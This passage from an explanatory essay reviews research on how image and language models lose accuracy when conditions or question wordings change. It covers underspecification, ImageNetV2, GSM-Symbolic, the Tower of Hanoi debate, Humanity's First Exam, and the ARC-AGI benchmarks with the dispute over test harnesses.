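Animals do this too. Geirhos et al. describe an experiment they heard about from a colleague, in which rats seemed to tell apart very similar colors in a maze despite having poor color vision. The rats turned out to be smelling the paint.

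### Underspecification

In the hospital example, the training data favor the wrong rule. Sometimes, though, many rules do equally well in training, and an arbitrary detail determines which one the system learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Programs trained in the same way should then behave differently from each other when conditions change, whereas they should all have the same defect if the data favor a shortcut.

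D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days an infection lasts. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. A β of 0.2 with a D of 10 gives 0.1 per day, and so does a β of 0.6 with a D of 2. Both pairs fit early case counts equally well, but in the model about 15% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 1.5% with the second. They found that the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started.

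They then trained ResNet-50, a common image network, 50 times on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines arbitrary details such as the network's starting values. They tested the 50 networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs, digitally altered versions of ImageNet photographs, and ObjectNet, a crowdsourced set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

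| Test | Average accuracy of the 50 networks | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Strongly altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Strong pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The 50 networks had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the spread in their accuracy was more than 20 times as large on pixelated ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict how accurate it would be after pixelation. This spread was still small compared with the overall drop, as all 50 networks lost more than half their accuracy on average when the images were pixelated. Underspecification can therefore explain why some networks did worse than others, but not why they all did badly.

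The same method gave similar results in medicine, though the samples were smaller. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the difference was larger than chance would easily explain. The evidence from a network for skin conditions was weaker, because its copies seemed to differ systematically on only one of the skin types, and the researchers called that result exploratory.

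Language models had the problem too. The team trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge how similar two sentences are. All did about equally well on the standard test, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between how strongly a version associated each job with women and the actual share of women in that job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

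### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model give a wrong answer. An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate how a small change to each pixel value in an image would affect the answer, then change every value in the direction that favors a wrong answer. Each change has almost no effect alone, but an image may have 150,000 pixel values. If each change moves the network's score by 0.0001, together they move it by 15.

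Geirhos and colleagues attribute adversarial examples partly to shortcut learning, because the changes affect faint patterns that predict the right answer in ordinary photographs. But adversarial examples are a separate problem from distribution shift. An attacker searches for the worst possible input for a particular network, while a new camera or hospital changes the inputs without being chosen to make the network fail. In a simplified mathematical model of a neural network, D'Amour and colleagues could choose a small shift in the inputs that tripled one network's error but barely affected another that was equally accurate on ordinary data. A network can therefore be easy to attack and still cope well with an ordinary change of conditions.

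### How large were the drops?

Researchers measured the effect of changed conditions mostly on image networks, and the best-known results date from 2019 to 2021.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They collected photographs from the same website and period and had online workers check the labels in the same way. Networks trained on ImageNet should have scored about the same on both test sets, but their accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new one. The best network's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

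Recht and colleagues concluded that the networks did worse on the new photographs because these were slightly harder and the networks were sensitive to such small differences. The results count against the suspicion that a decade of competition had tuned the networks to the old test, because the ranking of the networks hardly changed and the newer, more accurate ones lost slightly less accuracy.

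A year later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the new photographs were harder than intended. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the old set's difficulty using the share of workers who agreed with each photograph's label, but only about ten workers had rated each one. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each. A few will come up heads every time and look like two-headed coins. Similarly, some ambiguous photographs got high ratings by luck, and there were more of these among the new candidates than in ImageNet.

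When 40 workers rated each photograph, average agreement was 85% for the original ImageNet set and 81% for ImageNetV2. After correcting for this difference, about 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, 2024) notes that the two sets also differ in how many photographs have more than one valid label, which may be another cause. ImageNetV2 is therefore weak evidence of brittleness, since most of the drop came from photographs that people also found harder to label.

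ObjectNet is better evidence, because it varies things that people handle easily, such as the background, the viewpoint and the object's rotation. ResNet-50 scored 76% on ImageNet and 26% on ObjectNet. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because ObjectNet includes only 113 of the ImageNet categories, but the gap is very large. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a bigger network that had first trained on 300 million other images. Its score still fell, though by less, from 86% on ImageNet to 52% on ObjectNet.

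*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected ten datasets in which conditions change as they do in practice, for instance between hospitals, wildlife cameras, countries or years. With standard training, performance was substantially lower under the new conditions in all ten, and existing methods for coping with such changes did not close the gaps. One task was to identify land use from satellite images. A program trained on images from 2002 to 2013 was 55% accurate on images of the Americas from 2016 to 2018, and 33% accurate on images of Africa from the same years.

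However, the WILDS team chose the ten datasets because they showed a drop in performance. The team also describes several changes that caused no appreciable drop, including a change of location when recognizing objects from a car and a change of users when judging whether Yelp reviews are positive. WILDS shows that ordinary changes can seriously reduce performance, but it does not measure how often they do.

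All these scores come from networks that date from 2020 or earlier, so they are not estimates of how well current image or medical systems cope with new conditions.

### Does a better score still help?

For image networks, a higher score under the old conditions usually meant a higher score under the new ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple older methods to the best neural networks of the time, and measured each one's accuracy before and after a shift. When they plotted one accuracy against the other on suitably stretched scales, the models fell close to a straight line for many shifts, including ImageNetV2 and the satellite images. Training a model for longer or giving it more of the same data moved it along the line but not above it.

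This gives us more reason to trust that a model with a higher score on standard tests is the better model. But all the models on a line can still lose a lot of accuracy, as they did on ImageNetV2.

Miller and colleagues' result is compatible with that of D'Amour and colleagues, who found that ordinary accuracy did not predict how networks would handle altered images. D'Amour and colleagues tested 50 networks with almost the same ordinary accuracy, while Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracy varied widely. Differences on the standard test probably carry over to new conditions when they are as large as 20 points, but not when they are as small as 0.1 points.

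The pattern was weaker when the researchers added certain kinds of random noise to images, and it did not hold in a task from WILDS, in which models detect tumors in tissue samples from a new hospital. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models that were 95% accurate on samples from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is random guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Training on artificially altered images greatly reduced it but did not eliminate it.

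The models that score higher before a shift can even be the ones that score lower after it. In the scanner example, the rule that works better at the first hospital works worse at the second. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen without such an obvious shortcut. Errors in the training data, together with features that have no bearing on the right answer, can be enough to cause it.

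## Do language models still fail when a familiar question is altered?

They do, although the best models of late 2026 fail less often than earlier ones. The image networks in the last section lost accuracy when the photographs changed. The closest equivalent for a language model is answering a question correctly in one form but not in another that needs the same reasoning.

### Why common wordings might be easier

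Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model gives every possible token a probability, and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.7 if p was 50% and 4.6 if p was 1%. Training reduces this loss, so it favors models that give common text a high probability.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that this habit persists even in tasks where it should make no difference how common a piece of text is. (Autoregression means predicting each item in a sequence from the items before it.) They expected models to do worse on rare tasks, and on questions whose correct answer is an unlikely string of words. Bayes' rule shows why:

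P(answer | question) ∝ P(answer) × P(question | answer)

Suppose a model is asked to decode a message. Only sentence B matches the code, so the model should give sentence A zero probability. But if the model applies the code imperfectly, it might treat B as only 100 times better a match than A. If A is 1,000 times more common in ordinary text, the model will then favor A by 10 to 1.

McCoy and colleagues tested this with a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, which is commonly used online to hide spoilers, turns "stay" into "fgnl". GPT-4 was much better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 2, though a person would probably find the shift of 2 easier. It also did better when the hidden sentence was a likely one, decoding 51% of messages correctly, compared with 13% when the sentence was unlikely.

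A year later they repeated the test on o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. Reasoning had raised both figures a great deal but had not closed the gap.

### Keeping the logic and changing the rest

A model can score well on a public test because the questions and answers were in its training data. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the example in The Yale Review of GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended but much worse on later ones.

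Researchers can test whether a model has learned the method for solving a question by altering the question while keeping the solution steps the same. They might change the names and numbers, reword the question, or add an irrelevant sentence. The model should do about as well as before if it has learned the method, and worse if it has memorized the question or relies on a shortcut such as a familiar phrase.

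Comparing a model's performance on original and altered questions is only fair if the altered ones are no harder, which was the problem with ImageNetV2. Testers also need several versions of each question to tell a real weakness from an unlucky wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), for example, uses only questions with at least five valid wordings, including 902 from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems.

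### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, is also based on GSM8K. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. In one question, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the question asks how many balls were in the tube. The template replaces Sophie, the nephew and each number with a blank, and requires the numbers to add up. The researchers filled in every template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test.

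Most of the 25 models tested scored lower on the new versions than on the original questions, but for the best models the difference was tiny. GPT-4o averaged 94.9%, about the same as on the originals. Smaller models lost several points.

The scores fell further when the researchers added one or two clauses that required extra steps. GPT-4o went from 94.9% to 93.9% with one added clause and 88.0% with two. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, went from 82.1% to 64.8% and then 44.8%. But these questions were harder, so a lower score alone doesn't show brittleness.

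A better test was to add a clause that didn't affect the answer. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review quotes the most famous example. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five and answered 185.

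Adding an irrelevant clause to a math question lowered every tested model's accuracy. Phi-3-mini's fell by about 65 percentage points, GPT-4o's by 32 and o1-preview's by 17.5. Showing a model eight worked examples of the same question without the extra clause did not help. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data, not reasoning formally. They suggested that the models had learned to convert statements into arithmetic, so that a number followed by "smaller" became a subtraction.

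### How much of the drop was chance?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) criticized the statistics in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*. A model that has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly will not score exactly 95 on every set of 100. Its scores will vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) = 0.022, or about 2 percentage points.

For a model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard deviation of its score on 100 questions is 4 points. The variation between the 50 versions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had presented as surprising, was about what chance would produce. The original questions are also a single set of 100, so a model could easily score a few points higher on them by luck. For most of the models, taken individually, the drop from changing names and numbers was too small to rule this out. The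 critics also argued that the templates produced larger numbers than the original questions, which made the arithmetic harder.

This criticism is convincing about the names and numbers but not about the kiwi result, because a drop of 32 points on a test of this size is too large to be due to chance.

A different weakness of the kiwi questions is that the researchers did not give them to people. In conversation, people usually mention things because they matter, so a student might reasonably wonder whether the small kiwis were supposed to count. Nobody measured how many people would subtract them. Some probably would, but it's hard to believe that a third of competent adults would.

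These scores are for models from 2024. Newer models still have trouble with misleading details when researchers look for such failures, as in Wu and colleagues' test of impossible premises. But those questions were selected to be hard, and the results can't be compared with GPT-4o's results on the kiwi problem.

### Altered medical questions

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a different change, replacing the correct option in medical licensing exam questions with "None of the other answers". This removes the answer that a model may have learned to associate with certain symptoms, but a model that can work out why each remaining option is wrong should still choose the new one.

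The test used 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. All six models did worse on the altered questions than on the originals. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 for o3-mini, both of which reason at length, and by 38 for Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't.

DeepSeek-R1 got six fewer of the 68 questions right, which may be partly luck. Llama got 26 fewer right, far too many to be explained by luck. The change makes the questions harder for anyone, because ruling out every option takes more knowledge than recognizing the right one. Exam writers often avoid "none of the above" for similar reasons. Without results from doctors on the same questions, it is unclear how much of the drop is due to brittleness.

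### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, several of the Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues), which made puzzles larger without changing their rules. Its main example was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 10 take 1,023.

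"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models that reason at length, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on, with similar models that answer directly, on puzzles of increasing size. The direct models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did clearly better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds dropped to zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help, even though they then only had to carry it out.

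The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen, with the AI model Claude Opus listed as co-author. It made three objections:

- Models have a limit on how much they can write, and some stopped early and said that the list of moves was getting too long.
- Some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, this is impossible, but the Apple researchers counted every answer as a failure.
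- When Lawsen asked models for a program that solves a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, they wrote correct ones.

Lawsen later said he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes. But its point about impossible puzzles is correct, and it invalidates the results for the larger River Crossing puzzles.

The limit on length makes only the results for the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles meaningless. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, the list of moves alone would exceed the models' 64,000-token limit at 13 disks. But the models were already failing at around 8 to 10 disks, and a 10-disk solution needs only about 10,000 tokens. The puzzle is also a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could reproduce a program that solves it without working anything out.

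Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, which removes the problem of length, the models still went wrong at around 8 disks. When they limited River Crossing to solvable puzzles, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

A sudden collapse may also occur without any change in a model's skill at making each move. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time. With 7 disks, the puzzle takes 127 moves, so the model's chance of completing it without a mistake is 0.999¹²⁷, or 88%. That chance falls to 36% with 10 disks, which take 1,023 moves, and to under 2% with 12. Few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and the Apple researchers did not test any people on the task.

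These objections do not apply to one result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable three-pair River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had encountered few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs. McCoy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for rare tasks.

Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues had a language model solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without an error (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). Their software asked for one move at a time and had several copies of the model vote on each one. A 2025 model could therefore carry out the procedure at any length if something else kept track of the puzzle and caught mistakes.

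### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most recent large test of altered questions. It tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, some with images. In one, the model must name the color of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. In another, it must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

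The team identified 23 basic skills from about 500 prompts taken from social media, public lists of AI failures and elementary exams, then wrote new questions for each skill. A question qualified only if at least one of five models from early 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that it was simple, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure would look absurd. This produced 321 "seed" questions. The final test covers 20 of the skills with 136 families of questions, each made up of a seed and three variations. The variations change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

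The models answered each prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code. The main results use the measures from the first section, extended to whole families. These are the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models:

| Measure | What it credits | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | One correct answer to one prompt | 97.8% |
| Family pass@4 | Solving a family at least once | 100% |
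| Family pass^4 | Correct answers in all four attempts at all four prompts, or 16 in a row | 92.4% |

The 97.8% and the model's name come from Faisal's article. The other two figures agree with the technical report, in which the top five models all reach 100% on family pass@4 and the best of them reaches 92.4% on family pass^4. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores, 7.6 points for the best model, the Family Reliability Gap. The gap reached 80.1 points for the weakest model, which scored 18.6% on family pass^4. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's own flagship, scored 80.5%.

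Small faults sharply lower scores on the strict measure. Kelly and colleagues base it on pass^k, and under the usual formula a prompt with five correct answers out of six scores C(5, 4) / C(6, 4), or one third. If a family's score is the product of its four prompts' scores, one wrong answer out of 24 would reduce it from 1 to 0.33. Such partial credit would explain why 92.4% of 136 families is not a whole number.

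If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance of answering each prompt correctly and its errors were independent, it would get 16 in a row right 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). Its actual score was 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in particular prompts or families. It answers most families correctly every time but is persistently weak in a few, which is closer to brittleness than to random error.

Across the 18 models, about 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. These included mistakes about positions, directions and paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%), according to Faisal. Letting a model reason for longer improved its results on text and symbols much more than on images. A plausible explanation is that reasoning works on whatever the model has extracted from the picture, so it can't recover an object that the model missed.

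Like Wu and colleagues, the team selected questions that a model had failed, so the scores don't show how common such failures are in everyday use. The team used older models for this selection, though, and by November the best models had largely caught up. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes significant progress over the previous six months. Coverage is also uneven, with 13 families on following awkward constraints but only two on cause and effect, and none on analogies.

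The models compare better with people than the exam's name implies. Four people answered each seed question, and the team kept only those that at least three of them got right. Even on these questions, people averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8%. The published comparison does not include people answering 16 related prompts in a row. If their errors were independent, they would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time, although people's errors are probably concentrated in certain questions too.

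### Jagged intelligence

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues described this mixture of impressive results and elementary mistakes as a "jagged frontier" of AI capability, with some hard tasks inside it and some easy ones outside. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized the term "jagged intelligence" the following year.

Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that it is unsafe to infer from a language model's success on one kind of problem which similar problems it can solve. This inference usually works for people. A student who can do calculus, for example, can also add. You can therefore infer less from a model's high test score than from a person's. She also objects to giving models exams designed for humans, since those exams are meant for candidates who have not memorized a large part of the internet. She recommends borrowing a method from psychologists who study babies and animals.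 They can't ask their subjects how they reached an answer, so they design control experiments to rule out the less interesting explanations.

The results above support her on this point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability on one puzzle did not reliably predict its ability on an easier one, and few people would have expected a model capable of research mathematics to miscount coffee mugs.

Mitchell's explanation for these errors is more speculative. Language models learn by passively predicting text, while people are curious, have bodies, act on the world and care about the consequences. She takes the strange errors as evidence that a model's internal picture of the world, if it has one, is unlike ours. She may be right, but tests of altered questions can't establish this, because they only measure where a model fails. The results would be the same if the cause were a lack of training data for certain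 tasks or a poor system for processing images. The steady improvement in scores is some evidence for these ordinary causes, since the newer models don't have bodies either.

### People stumble too

The usual reply to Mitchell is that people also fail when a question is reworded. The classic evidence comes from a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people are asked which cards they need to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". If the cards show A, D, 3 and 7, the answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with something other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 3.

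In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida the same problem in another form. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and each of four cards showed either what a person was drinking or how old a person was. Nearly three-quarters of the students correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, but none solved the version with letters and numbers. The logic was identical, so the whole difference came from the content. The students' drop was larger than GPT-4o's on the kiwi questions.

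Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave Wason's task and two other kinds of logic problem to people and language models. Both were more accurate when the content was familiar or believable (*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*). Failing a reworded problem therefore does not prove that a system cannot reason, because people who can reason, such as the students in Florida, also fail such problems.

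But people do cope better with some changes. Martha Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested letter puzzles such as "if a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to?" They then shuffled the alphabet and showed the new order, so the next letter was no longer the usual one. People stayed accurate, but the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, and that GPT-4 did about as well as people once it could run code to do the counting. If so, the models could work out the analogy but failed at the simpler step of counting. The user gets a wrong answer either way, but a counting problem is much easier to fix than an inability to reason by analogy.

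People's mistakes, too, are more than lapses of attention. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people and language models on everyday reasoning, using questions such as where Chicago is in relation to Ali if he faces it and then turns right. (It is on his left.) Later in the session, the researchers repeated the questions each person had got wrong, to check whether the errors were random. The second answers were moderately consistent with the first, more so for some kinds of question than for others.

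## Can AI systems solve kinds of puzzle they have not seen before?

The questions in the last section were mostly variations on familiar kinds, such as school arithmetic. A harder test of flexibility gives a system an unfamiliar kind of puzzle and measures how quickly it learns. The best-known such tests are the three versions of Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on the newest version, but with only one of the two test harnesses.

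### Why measure learning instead of skill?

Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by adding training data or built-in knowledge. Suppose two programs play a new board game equally well, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. They would get the same score on a test of skill, but the first will probably adapt much faster if the rules change.

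He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form, for each task:

efficiency = (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing to the task) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its average efficiency over a range of tasks. His full definition relies on the lengths of the shortest programs that would produce certain results, which nobody can calculate in general. ARC is a practical substitute. It requires only knowledge that Chollet believes people have from birth or infancy, such as what an object is, and provides only a few examples to learn from.

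### A grid puzzle

An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colors. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. A very easy puzzle in this style might have three pairs:

- A blue shape of six cells and a red shape of two become the blue shape alone.
- A green shape of five cells and a blue shape of three become the green shape alone.
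- A yellow shape of four cells, a green shape of two and a single red cell become the yellow shape alone.

The rule "keep the largest shape" works for all three pairs, while "keep the blue shape" works for the first but not the second. If the new grid has a red shape of seven cells and a yellow shape of three, the answer is the same grid without the yellow shape.

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, and about five minutes to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several steps, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, explains that each step depends on the result of the one before. Official scores come from private puzzles, so a model cannot simply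 memorize the answers.

### Search, training and reasoning

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by program search. Its developers wrote a library of small operations, and the program tried combinations of them until one turned every example input into the correct output. The combination "find the shapes, select the largest, erase the rest" would solve the puzzle above. With 100 operations there are a million three-step combinations and 10 billion five-step ones, so the search soon becomes impractical. The search also fails if a puzzle needs an operation that nobody wrote, much as MYCIN failed when it lacked a rule.

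Test-time training raised the best competition score on ARC-AGI-1 to 53.5% in 2024. Training ordinarily ends before anyone uses the model, but in test-time training the model also trains briefly on each puzzle before solving it. Developers can make exercises from the three example pairs by hiding one output at a time and having the model predict it from the other two pairs. Rotating and mirroring the grids gives eight versions of each exercise, or 24 in all, and swapping colors gives many more. The model adjusts its internal numbers to do better on these exercises, then answers the real question. It can discard the adjustments before the next puzzle.

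Long reasoning needs no such adjustment. A model can write out a possible rule, check it against the examples and try another if it fails. OpenAI's o1 and o3 made progress on ARC-AGI-1 this way from late 2024, while models that answer directly still did poorly on it in March 2026. ARC-AGI-2 was initially too hard for reasoning models as well, and the ARC Prize Foundation described their early results as "common and complete failure".

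| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | | ARC Prize |
| Late 2025 | NVARC, the competition winner | 24% | $0.20 | ARC Prize |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | ARC Prize |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop | 54% | $30 | ARC Prize |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | | ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | | OpenAI |

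NVARC, a small model, used test-time training and many artificial puzzles. In a refinement loop, software has a model propose a solution, tests it on the examples and returns the errors so the model can try again. By mid-2026, such help was no longer necessary. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both grid tests at a negligible cost per puzzle.

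### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with games. The player sees a screen of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen explains the controls, the rules or the goal, and the model is told only that it is playing a game and should win.

The player has to find out what each action does, learn the rules well enough to predict what will happen, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Every game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later ones combine what the player has learned with new elements. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also rejected levels that random play would complete more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for some of the opening ones.

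ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and used it only if at least two of them completed every level. So when ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one, and a typical person might still fail many of them. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, which it calls the semi-private set.

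### How ARC Prize scores the games

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number a person takes. Let h be the human baseline, which is the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, and let a be the model's number. Then:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A level that the model does not complete scores zero. (The equation printed in the paper would allow scores of up to 1.32, but the paper's text and *VISTA* (2026), a later study that uses the same measure, both give the limit as 1.15.)

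Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, totaling 15. Suppose people need 10 actions for each level, and a model completes the first three in 10, 20 and 25 actions before getting stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.16, so its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.16) / 15, or 13%. A game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 6/15, or 40%, in this example.

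A model's score is therefore not the percentage of games it solves. If it completed every level but took twice as many actions as people, it would score 25%. ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people on a level. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, just within this limit each time, would score about 0.27%.

Thinking between moves does not count as an action, so the score ignores how much computation the model uses. It measures how much experience of a game the model needs, which is close to what Chollet wanted to measure.

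### From 0.5% to 99.9%

These are ARC Prize's official scores on ARC-AGI-3:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The first score is revised. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of only 0.25% for Opus 4.6 in March, when the baseline was the second-best of the ten people. ARC Prize switched the baseline to the median in April.

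ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the Provider Adapter, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected models to keep needing more actions than people, even in games they solved.

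Astra kept unusually precise notes, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned in a compact algebraic shorthand that it made up as it went along. In a separate test, it could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, then another for combat and a third for the patrols, and checked their predictions against the screen. In doing so, a data-driven system built a rule-based one. This works because the rules of a game are few and fixed, whereas nobody could have listed all the facts about a patient that MYCIN might need.

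### Does the harness deserve the credit?

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction, which condenses a long history to fit within the model's limits. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That was 34 points higher than its best score with the Standard harness.

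ARC Prize originally opposed using harnesses for official scores, and it had good evidence for that position. A team at Duke University had built a harness after studying a few of the public games. On a version of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness contained its designers' strategies, which worked in some games and didn't help in others.

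In July, OpenAI objected to the official ARC-AGI-3 harness because it discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol completing all six levels of a game in which no leading model had officially got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's score of 38.3% with the official 7.8%. That is almost a fivefold increase, but OpenAI claimed only to have tripled its scores, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games.

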